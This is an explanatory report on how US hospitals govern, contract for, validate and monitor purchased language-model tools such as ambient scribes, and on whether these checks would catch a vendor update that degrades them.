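# How hospitals test and monitor purchased language-model tools, and whether they could catch a harmful vendor update

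## What hospitals buy, and which parts can change after purchase

Hospitals buy software built on large language models to write visit notes, draft replies to patients, summarise charts and answer questions about records. The application vendor sells the finished product, and the model developer, often a different company, trains the language model inside it. Either can change the product after the hospital has tested it and started using it. Hospitals' checks on these tools include governance committees, contract terms, tests on their own patients' records, routine monitoring and incident reporting. Whether these checks would catch an update that made a tool less safe depends first on what parts the tool has and who can change each one.

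A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by repeatedly making this prediction and adding the result to the text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, such as a request to summarise a visit. The model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which in an ordinary hospital product stay the same from one patient to the next until somebody replaces them. Products usually add some randomness to the choice of each fragment, so the same recording can produce two differently worded notes, and a tester who runs a case once sees only one of many possible outputs. The model also favours likely text, which may be false.

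### The tools, and how many hospitals use them

Hospitals had computer models long before they bought language-model tools. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) distinguishes predictive AI, which estimates the likelihood of an outcome such as a fall or a readmission, from generative AI, which creates new text, images or audio. A sepsis alert is predictive AI, while any tool that uses a language model to write prose is generative AI.

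The best known of the newer tools is the ambient scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. Another tool drafts replies to patients' messages. Arnett, in the trade magazine *24×7* in 2026, describes one at Stanford Medicine Children's Health, supplied by Epic, the largest US seller of electronic record systems. It uses the patient's message and information from the chart to draft a reply, which the clinician edits and sends. In an 11-month study there with 61 clinicians, paediatric staff used the drafts in about 13% of messages and obstetric staff in about 18%. Summarising tools condense a chart for a nurse taking over a shift or for the next place of care, or write the summary a patient takes home at discharge. Chat tools answer typed questions. Boston Children's Hospital has one that searches the hospital's internal documents and links to the page each answer came from.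 Others do the same with a patient's chart.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's technology survey, fielded between April and October 2025. Weighted to represent the country, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 73% used ambient documentation. Fewer used drafted portal messages (42%), discharge summaries for patients (34%), summaries for nursing handover (33%) or chatbots for patients (32%).

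Use grew a little less steeply than the headline comparison suggests. Everson and colleagues put it at 31.5% in 2024, but their survey covered only language models integrated with the electronic record. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, still nearly double. The survey also counts a hospital as a user whether it has a scribe in every consulting room or a pilot in one clinic, so it gives little indication of how many patients are seen with these tools.

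Among the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, 61% had tools from the developer of their record system, and 29% had tools they called self-developed. (Many hospitals use more than one source.) Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" usually means that the hospital adapted a commercial model, for instance by writing its own instructions for it. The in-house chatbots that Arnett describes at Stanford Medicine Children's and Boston Children's both ran on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. A hospital that builds a tool this way does the application vendor's job itself but still depends on a model developer.

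Hospitals use different suppliers for different tools. Of the hospitals that generated portal messages, 77% relied solely on their record-system developer, while 83% of those with patient-facing chatbots relied solely on other suppliers. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) found that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic's system had adopted or were installing a scribe in June 2025. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of these installations, so a change at any one of those companies can reach many hospitals at once.

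### One scribe, layer by layer

In a hypothetical visit, a woman with diabetes tells her doctor that she stopped taking her metformin two weeks ago because it upset her stomach. On her way out, she adds that her chest felt tight on the stairs yesterday. A phone on the desk is recording the visit, and an AI scribe will turn the recording into a note.

Speech recognition software first converts the sound to text and labels who said what. It usually has its own model, which the application vendor may have built or may rent from a speech company. If a new version is worse at recognizing quiet speech from across a room, the transcript may omit the remark about the stairs, and no later step can recover it.

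The vendor's software then assembles the language model's input, which includes the transcript and the vendor's standing instructions. The patient and doctor never see these instructions, which cover the note's headings and length, what to leave out, and what to do when the speakers are unclear. An instruction to leave out small talk is sensible, but a slightly stronger version could lead the model to omit this patient's sentence about her chest from the note, because she said it in passing after the examination was over.

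Many scribes also retrieve information from the record, such as the medication list or the last visit's note. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher at the Technical University of Munich whom Arnett interviewed, warns that "retrieval can fail silently" when the stored material is incomplete or out of date, or when the model blends it with things it learned in training. An old medication list could lead the model to write that the patient takes metformin daily, which would look normal in the note of a person with diabetes.

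The whole package goes to the model developer's model, typically over a network connection to a data centre, and the model returns a draft. Model developers often offer a dated version, which stays the same until they retire it, and a general name, which they can point to a newer version at any time. A vendor that uses the general name can therefore end up using a different model without changing its own code.

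The vendor and the model developer may both run safety filters on this exchange. Some filters block abusive or forbidden content, and others look for statements that the transcript doesn't support. A filter can miss harmful or unsupported content, and it can also remove correct content. For example, after a threshold change, a filter meant to stop the scribe from giving medical advice might delete a line telling the patient to seek urgent care, even though the doctor said it.

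Finally, the draft goes into the electronic record, in the fields that the connection between the two systems specifies. The hospital chooses the settings: the template for each specialty, which departments have access, and how long to keep the audio.

| Layer | Who controls it | Can it change without the hospital acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Application vendor or its speech supplier | Yes |
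| Vendor's instructions | Application vendor | Yes |
| Retrieval of records | Application vendor and record-system developer; the hospital owns the content | Yes |
| Language model | Model developer; the vendor chooses which version to call | Yes, through either company |
| Safety filters | Application vendor and model developer | Yes |
| Electronic record | Record-system developer; the hospital schedules many upgrades | In part |
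| Hospital settings | Hospital | Rarely, though a vendor update can alter a default or the effect of a setting |

The table shows which changes are usually technically possible, though a contract can restrict them. Without such a contract, companies outside the hospital can change five of the seven layers. The hospital sees one product name and perhaps one version number, which may stay the same when the underlying model changes.

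Vendors update their products to correct errors and close security holes, so a hospital that blocked changes to every layer would also keep the faults those updates fix. But Francisco Rodriguez Campos of ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, told Arnett that new versions do not always perform better than older ones, and urged hospitals to review outputs, especially after updates.

### Hallucination, omission and sign-off

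Unsupported claims are one of two broad groups of errors that a reviewer can find when comparing a generated note with its source. They are statements that the source contradicts or does not support. "Hallucination" refers to the unsupported claims that the model invents, such as a normal heart examination that the doctor never performed. If speech recognition transcribes a patient's "fifteen" as "fifty" and the model copies the error, the note contains an unsupported claim but not a hallucination, and a better language model may well repeat the mistake.

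An omission is a clinically relevant fact that the source contains and the output lacks, such as the chest tightness missing from the note or, in Busch's example, a lung nodule that a radiologist reported and a summary leaves out. Busch worries more about omissions than hallucinations because the shortened text stays coherent and grammatical, so the reader has no reason to suspect a gap. In a trial that Busch helped run, a language model rewrote cancer patients' CT reports in plain words. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the rewritten reports and clinically relevant omissions in 7%. Those rates come from one task and one model, so they don't carry over to scribes, but they suggest that a hospital counting only invented statements could miss about half of the problems.

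The standard protection against both kinds of error is clinician sign-off. A clinician reads the draft, corrects it and accepts it under their own name before it enters the record or goes to the patient, and is then responsible for it. Boston Children's takes the same position on its chatbot. Sarah Lindenauer, who leads innovation strategy there, told Arnett that all responsibility for a care decision rests with the clinician.

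How much protection sign-off gives depends on what the signer already knows. The doctor who signs a scribe's note was in the room and can check the draft against their memory of the visit, at least if they read it soon afterwards and not at the end of a clinic of twenty patients. A nurse who receives a chart summary has usually not read the chart, because the summary is meant to save that reading. The nurse may notice an odd statement but, without having read the chart, cannot tell what is missing. A chatbot that answers patients directly has no sign-off unless the hospital has a person check its answers.

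### What regulators check, and what they leave to the hospital

No single US agency follows a hospital AI tool from design to retirement. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agencies divide the oversight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device before it goes on sale. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems. The agency that runs Medicare has influence through payment and its conditions for taking part, and other authorities handle privacy and deceptive marketing.

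Much therefore depends on whether a tool counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from that category, on four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains the first, that the software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument. Second, it must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. Third, it must support a health professional's decision about care. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not need to rely primarily on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this last condition in full.

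On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, mostly in developers' favour. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) describes the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation as the most consequential change. The agency now more openly allows such software to stay outside device review, but according to an analysis in the National Law Review, it left open how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate option. The condition about independent review is hard to apply to language models. *FDA loosens the reins*, from the law firm McDermott, advises companies whose tools rely on these models to consider whether clinicians can access the training data well enough to complete that review. In practice, a clinician who has time can check a sentence against the chart but can do very little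 to check it against billions of weights. The legal exemption therefore depends on the same human reading that tends to miss omissions.

The Cures Act also excludes from the device definition administrative software and record-keeping functions that do not interpret patient data for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only writes down what was said comes close to fitting those exclusions. One that adds a suggested diagnosis is providing decision support, and would have to meet the four conditions or face review as a device. A vendor may be able to turn the first kind into the second in an afternoon by editing a few lines of the tool's instructions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the FDA has added examples that may affect language models used for summarising, so the boundary is still changing. If a tool falls outside the device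 definition, the FDA tests neither the original product nor its updates.

Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, an ambient scribe that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is. NHS England also expects the organisation that deploys a scribe to make its own clinical safety assessment in addition to the supplier's. The EU's AI Act likewise places duties on hospitals that deploy high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it in use, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would not apply to a scribe that falls into neither group.

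A regulation that ONC finalised in 2023 required developers of certified record systems to let users see, among other things, a predictive tool's known risks and how its developer maintained and updated it, as Healthcare Dive reported at the time. From January 2025 the list, known in the field as a model card, ran to 31 items, and developers also had to apply risk management to the tools. ONC has now abolished both duties. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the agency's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. The new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to a notice from Congress's audit office, GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

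Most of the public comments opposed the removal, though ONC has a point about the bedside. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who used the card to compare a vendor's promises with the tool's behaviour. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty covered predictive tools supplied as part of a certified record system. The removal therefore matters less for scribes, since a separately purchased note-writer was generally not covered anyway. It matters more for tools that come with the record system, because hospitals could until now expect a statement of how the developer would maintain them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into the purchase agreement and to demand them again with every model update.

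## Governance committees and purchase contracts

A maintenance statement with every model update helps only if someone at the hospital decides what it should cover and reads it. Many hospitals give both jobs to an AI governance committee, which can approve a tool, attach conditions to the approval, suspend the tool and retire it. The power to suspend matters most for updates, because a committee that votes only at purchase cannot act when the vendor later changes the tool.

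Hospitals already had other groups to review new software. A purchasing office negotiates the price and terms. An ethics board considers whether a use is fair and whether it should require patients' consent. An information-security review covers who can reach the data, how the vendor encrypts it and what happens after a breach. An AI scribe could pass all of these reviews and still leave chest pain out of its notes, because none of them compares the notes with what was said during the visits.

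### One request, from intake to review date

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), published in April, gives a detailed template for handling requests for AI tools. The council is a coalition of care providers, insurers, device makers and software firms that advises the US government on threats to the sector. Under the template, a cardiology clinic that wants an ambient scribe would start by describing the problem, explaining why a method without AI would not be enough, and stating who will use the tool and how often.

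The request then gets a risk tier. A failure in a low-tier tool, such as email autocomplete, would not affect care and would be easy for users to spot. A medium-tier tool supports decisions, but people keep full control and review every output. A high-tier tool substantially influences important decisions, for example by recommending drug doses, and a critical-tier tool acts almost on its own where lives are at stake. A scribe fits best in the medium tier, since a doctor signs every note. But the council's definition of that tier assumes that validation catches the errors, and a doctor's sign-off is a weak check for omissions. The clinic's scribe may therefore get less scrutiny than it needs.

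The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, companies and patient groups, has a tool for rating different kinds of risk separately. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) lists eleven ratings for patient safety alone, including how hard the output is to monitor and how much time remains to intervene if it is wrong. A scribe whose notes a doctor always reviews would rate as low risk on human oversight, but as high risk on data transparency if the hospital knows nothing about the data behind the model. Separate ratings make it easier to see where the risks are, though someone still has to decide how much scrutiny a tool with mixed ratings needs.

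The committee next asks the vendor for evidence. On the council's long list of questions for vendors, the most useful item for later updates is probably the bill of materials, which lists the models, outside services and other components in the product. The hospital may learn from it which company's language model writes its notes. The committee also asks how the vendor tested the tool, how it watches for declining performance, whether it offers a test environment, and what existing customers think of the tool.

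The committee can then approve the scribe, reject it or approve it with conditions. For the cardiology clinic, the conditions might be a limit of 20 clinicians, English-language visits only, training before anyone gets access, and a report after three months. Such conditions also limit the damage from a bad update, since a fault reaches fewer patients when the tool has 20 users instead of 2,000.

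Approval should also come with a named owner and a review date. In the council's chart of responsibilities, the "business owner", here someone from the cardiology clinic, is accountable for validating the tool and monitoring its performance. That person knows the work best but also asked for the tool, and so may be slow to report that it has got worse. The chief information-security officer is accountable for vetting the vendor, while clinical leaders only advise, as expected in a document from a cybersecurity working group. A hospital that copied the chart unchanged could end up with a thorough security review and little clinical judgement. Reassessment comes once a year or when the contract is up for renewal.

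### Stanford's lifecycle, and a network that screens its vendors

Stanford Health Care has run such a process, called the Responsible AI Lifecycle, since 2023. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Staff assign a proposed tool to a risk tier and do the assessments that tier requires, called FURM (Fair, Useful, Reliable Models). Once the tool is live, they monitor whether it runs without faults, produces accurate output, and brings the expected benefit. Where applicable, an ethics assessment gathers stakeholders' views on the tool's benefits, risks, burdens and fairness, and on whether to tell patients about it. For automated tasks, the finance team uses standard estimates to project savings in money and time, along with any new revenue.

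ChatEHR, a system that lets staff ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window, is an example of the lifecycle. The team first piloted two narrower uses of the same technology. One summarised records before appointments at an ear, nose and throat clinic, for 29 patients and three physicians over six weeks. The other drafted shift summaries for nurses, and six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and potential harm. The chat window was opened to 15 users in January 2025 and to more than 150 by June. The team expected people to use it mostly for summaries, so it required a test of summary quality before release. In September 2025 Stanford opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, and used a training video to stress checking the output before relying on it.

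For each automated task, Stanford's team keeps a set of real records with answers that clinicians have agreed on. It reruns that set whenever the underlying model changes or the model's developer announces plans to retire it, and uses the results to decide whether to switch models. Stanford can do this because it built the system and chooses the model. An earlier in-house tool let staff choose among 18 models from five developers. Shah and colleagues present building in-house as a way to keep control that health systems lose with commercial products. Their team of engineers and data scientists works within the hospital's IT department. A hospital that buys a finished scribe usually can't choose the model and doesn't have such a team.

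Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, divides the work among a steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on AI and automation. Every proposed use of a tool, whether built in-house or bought, goes through a structured evaluation of its clinical impact, risk to patients, privacy implications and fit with the network's priorities. Members of the programme have also published a method for evaluating vendors' products, which also checks that the project has a senior sponsor. This approach is closer to what most hospitals need, since most of them buy their tools. But buying tools makes the network more dependent on what vendors disclose. It has to wait to be told when a model changes, whereas Stanford's engineers change ChatEHR's model themselves.

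### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits US hospitals, and CHAI issued voluntary guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (CHAI, 2025). It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Under the guidance, the governance group can be part of an existing committee. It should include someone with technical expertise, cover purchased tools and AI embedded in other software as well as the hospital's own tools, and keep the hospital's board informed.

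The guidance warns that a tool's performance can change when its developer updates it, and tells hospitals to settle during contracting who will monitor the tool. It also advises them to stay in contact with each vendor, so that they can run an unplanned performance check when they learn of a model change. During procurement, it says, hospitals should ask whether the vendor is willing to tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents their own patients.

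Joint Commission and CHAI recommend more frequent checks for tools that are closer to decisions about care, and consider periodic checks enough for tools that help with documentation. Many scribes would therefore get only periodic checks, although the next doctor may learn about a patient's chest pain only from the note. The guidance also recommends including audit rights in data-use agreements. These rights would let a hospital check what the vendor does with patients' records, but not necessarily whether the tool's notes have got worse.

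On 27 May 2026, CHAI (2026) released playbooks on eight topics, including managing outside vendors, after workshops and consultation with more than 100 healthcare organisations. On 1 June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for organisations that use AI responsibly. Its leaders intend the certificate to suit small rural clinics as well as major systems, according to Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* states that the programme does not certify individual products. In August, URAC, another accrediting body, gave its first healthcare AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, according to Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*.

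In July, Hackensack Meridian Health announced in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it had earned the first Joint Commission certificate for responsible use of AI. Joel Klein, its chief digital and information officer, described the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The inspector picked a tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data behind the evaluation and the reasoning behind the risk tier. The inspector then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. An emergency nurse answered that its output was one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

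An inspection like this would reveal a hospital whose committee is described in its policies but does no work. It would be much less likely to reveal a harmful update, because the inspector reviews the hospital's process and does not test the tool. If an update had caused a scribe to omit symptoms, the hospital would still have the scribe's contract, evaluation and risk tier on file.

### The contract terms that later control depends on

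A committee can suspend a tool on its own, but it needs the vendor's cooperation for almost everything else. Morgan Lewis' *AI in Healthcare* (2026) points out that ordinary software contracts concentrate on licensing and availability. A scribe's notes can get worse while the service remains available. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample clauses to fill this gap. The figures below are its suggestions, and hospitals can negotiate others.

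| Term | What the council suggests |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Release notes 30 days before a planned update; 72 hours' notice for security patches |
| Test environment | Every update goes there before it reaches clinicians |
| Refusal | The hospital may delay or reject an update that does not meet its validation criteria |
| Rollback | The vendor supports a return to the previous version if an update causes instability or worse performance |
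| Logs and audit | System logs after an incident; inspection of the vendor on 30 days' notice |
| Incident notice | Two hours for critical incidents and 24 for others; 48 hours if performance falls by more than an agreed amount |
| Exit | 90 days' notice to leave without cause; data back within 30 days; up to 40 hours of help with the move |

The sample clauses do not include version pinning, which keeps a tool on a named model version until the hospital agrees to change. They do include a similar right to delay or reject an update, but the update goes ahead unless the hospital objects in time. The hospital can object only if the update has failed its validation criteria, so the right is of little use to a hospital that has never written any. Pinning ends when the developer retires the model, so a pinning clause should also require the vendor to pass on retirement dates as soon as it learns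 them.

Some of the wording is ambiguous. The council advises hospitals to require their own approval for updates that modify the model's "architecture", change security defaults, alter data processing or affect connections with other systems. Architecture normally means a model's basic design, so a developer could retrain a model without changing its architecture, and a vendor could rewrite the scribe's standing instructions without changing the model at all. Either change could alter every note the clinic produces. The sample clause on release notes more broadly covers "all functional changes", but the vendor would decide whether an edited instruction counts as one. A safer contract would name every layer of the scribe that an outside company can change.

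The performance guarantees have a similar problem. The sample clause guarantees a minimum accuracy but leaves the number and the method blank, and it lists precision and recall as alternatives. Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. These measures suit a sepsis alert, which is either right or wrong about each patient, but not a visit note, which has many acceptable versions. For the 48-hour warning to be triggered by a scribe's errors, the hospital and the vendor would have to agree on a measure, such as the number of unsupported claims and omissions per hundred notes, and on who counts them.

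The test environment helps only if it runs the same model, instructions and filters as the live product. Many hospitals may not have a suitable one. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), which reports on a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, describes significant gaps in both validation and testing environments. Logs let a hospital trace a fault to its cause. If each note records which versions of the model and instructions produced it, staff can compare notes from before and after a change. The sample clauses provide for logs during an incident, when somebody has already noticed the problem. For tools in the critical tier, the council also suggests an annual SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls but not the quality of the notes.

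A hospital can return to an older version of a tool only if that version still exists. If the vendor has dismantled it or the model developer has switched it off, a promise to support rollback is of little use, and the hospital can only stop using the tool. Exit terms therefore matter even to a satisfied customer. A clinic can go back to typing its own notes within a day, but leaving a record system takes much longer, so a hospital's threat to leave puts less pressure on that system's vendor.

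It is unclear how often vendors accept such terms. The council's guide gives no figures, but it lists one-sided contracts and vendors who refuse to sign the hospital's privacy agreement among the risks hospitals face. CHAI lists limited negotiating power as a particular difficulty for community health centres. Its vendor playbook reproduces AI addendums from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente, so at least some large buyers draft such terms.

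Vendors are probably more willing to notify hospitals of updates than to let hospitals refuse them. A company that runs one version of its product for hundreds of hospitals can send them all the same release notes at little cost, but a right to refuse updates is much more expensive because the company has to keep an old version running for every customer that refuses. Small hospitals are therefore more likely to get notice of updates than a right to refuse them, especially with so few large scribe vendors to choose from.

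### A feature that nobody bought

Suppose an upgrade to a record system that a hospital has owned for ten years adds a button that summarises the patient's chart. Nobody fills in an intake form, because there is no new purchase, and the contract may predate AI clauses. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council, many organisations discover when they draw up an inventory that their record systems have activated AI features, or that medical devices have gained them through updates, without any AI risk assessment. Most hospitals with generative AI get at least some of it from their record-system developer.

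The committee formally has authority over the new button. The Joint Commission's guidance includes embedded AI, and Hackensack Meridian requires a review of every use. But the committee can review only what it knows about, and a survey of 51 healthcare organisations suggests that many committees learn of new AI features by chance. Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025) reports the results, which come from the foundation of CHIME, an association of hospital IT executives. Of the organisations surveyed, 84% had an AI governance committee, but only five, or about 10%, used automated monitoring to detect AI capabilities in their products. About half relied on informal discovery and about half on vendors' release notes.

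The 10% figure needs some care. It concerns the detection of AI, which is different from keeping an inventory, and some of the other 46 organisations may maintain a perfectly good list by hand. The sample is also small. Even if the 51 were a random selection of US health systems, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. And Censinet sells risk-management software to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in the gap. (Its chief executive, Ed Gaudet, also co-led the work on the council's guide.)

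The 84% needs even more care, because only 59% of the organisations had a formal, documented process requiring approval before anyone put an AI tool into use. At least 13 of the 43 with a committee therefore had no such rule, and it is doubtful whether a committee that staff can bypass governs anything. Stricter definitions produce much lower numbers. CHAI puts the share of health systems with a formal governance framework below 30%. HFMA, the association of healthcare finance managers, counts 18% with a mature programme, meaning an AI strategy and a governance structure at a later stage of development. The surveys asked different questions of different people, but their results are consistent with many organisations setting up a committee and far fewer giving it working procedures.

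The council suggests that staff look for AI already in the hospital by searching network traffic for calls to known AI services, watching for lookups of those services' internet addresses, checking for programs that use unusual amounts of computing power, and comparing the hospital's devices with the FDA's list of those that contain AI. These methods would catch an employee pasting records into a public chatbot but could easily miss the summary button. If the record system runs in its vendor's cloud, the request to the language model goes from the vendor's data centre to the developer's without crossing the hospital's network.

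For embedded features, the hospital depends on the vendor's release notes and on somebody reading them. It can reduce this dependence by asking at the next renewal for new AI features to arrive switched off, and by treating the decision to switch one on as a purchase, with an intake form, a tier and an owner. A fair test of whether a committee has the powers of a governance committee is whether it can tell the IT department to leave a feature off until the review is finished.

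### The same name on a different model

Suppose that eighteen months ago a committee approved software that drafts discharge summaries, based on the vendor's test results and a trial on one ward. The vendor has since switched the product to a newer language model without changing its name. Whether the tool is still approved depends on whether the committee approved the product in general or only the version it reviewed.

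If the committee approved the product, the approval still stands. The contract, evaluation and risk tier on file are genuine, but the evaluation describes a model that no longer writes the summaries. If the committee approved a specific model version, the approval ended the day the model changed, and the hospital has been using an unapproved tool since. The council's sample clauses support this stricter reading, because they require the vendor to revalidate the model after any update and to supply new documentation, including a change log, with each version. However, the vendor does that testing, and its test cases may look nothing like the patients on the ward.

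An annual review may not help much. If the vendor changed the model a month after a review, the new model could write summaries for 11 months before the committee looked at the tool again. Even then, someone would have to notice that the version had changed. Newswire's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* reports a survey in which 37% of respondents had incomplete tracking of data inputs and model versions, and 33% said that unclear ownership between departments was slowing their governance work. Budgets for this work are also small. According to Advisory Board (2025), small hospitals devoted a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets for 2026 to AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large systems.

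One reasonable objection to making approval lapse with every update is the workload. A hospital with 50 AI tools, each updated four times a year, would face 200 reviews annually. The committee would soon approve updates without reviewing them, or vendors would learn to describe every change as minor. Waiting for approval would also delay updates that fix faults now harming patients.

The council's chart assigns the testing of updates to the IT team and the tool's owner, which suggests a compromise. The committee could approve a specific version, let the owner accept new versions that pass an agreed test, and review only those that fail or that change what the tool does. This would keep the workload manageable, but the arrangement would depend almost entirely on the test. The test would have to finish within the 30 days' notice and represent the hospital's own patients well enough to show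 a difference that the vendor's testing missed.

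## Local validation before a tool goes live

A hospital needs to know how well a tool worked before an update to judge whether the update made it worse. Local validation, which means testing the tool on the hospital's own patients, records and workflow before relying on it, can provide that baseline. For the cardiology clinic's scribe, the test would use the clinic's real visits, its desk microphones and the note templates its doctors prefer.

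### Evidence from elsewhere

Vendors have usually tested their products already, and some do it carefully. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared an ambient scribe's notes with physicians' own reference notes in five specialties. Employees of Suki, a scribe company, took part in the study, so its results call for some caution. But even a fully independent study would only show how the scribe performed on those recordings with those settings, and the buyer's clinics may sound quite different.

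Public medical benchmarks resemble clinical work even less. Most are fixed sets of questions with known answers, like a licensing exam. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 studies in which only 5% used real patient data to evaluate language models. The questions can also end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorized answers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are nearly all Google employees, accepts benchmarks as a starting point but considers them insufficient for validating real-world performance.

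If a tool has regulatory clearance, a regulator has accepted the developer's evidence for a stated use. The regulator does not check whether the tool works at each hospital that buys it.

User satisfaction is the easiest evidence to collect, and hospitals collect a lot of it. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) reviews six published evaluations of AI scribes in real use. Five systematically measured both time and satisfaction, but none made a structured comparison of the scribe's notes with human ones. Users may also be satisfied with a scribe while knowing that its notes contain errors. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 clinicians after a 16-week trial at Gold Coast Hospital in Australia. Of the 43 who replied, 88% thought the scribe produced a good note and 47% had seen it hallucinate,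 so at least a third must have thought it produced a good note despite having seen it hallucinate.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known argument for local validation comes from predictive AI. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs, and a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Hundreds of hospitals had switched on Epic's sepsis model, which scored each inpatient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

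Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on their own patients and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of the flagged hospitalisations (about 12%), so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

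The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to have come more from how Epic defined and dated sepsis than from unusual patients in Michigan. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore be counted as predicting sepsis that a doctor had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public-health and Medicare authorities, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

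Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases than intended, and no error message would have appeared. The first version, still running in the background for comparison, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The study used one definition of sepsis throughout, so this time the variation did come from the sites.

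### What is still local about a general model

This reasoning may not apply to a scribe. A sepsis score is a formula that a developer fits to past patients, and it can fail where patients or billing habits differ. A general language model's training text doesn't come from any single hospital, so a different mix of patients won't necessarily weaken the model. If outside tests show that the model can correctly describe metformin, a hospital gains little by testing that again.

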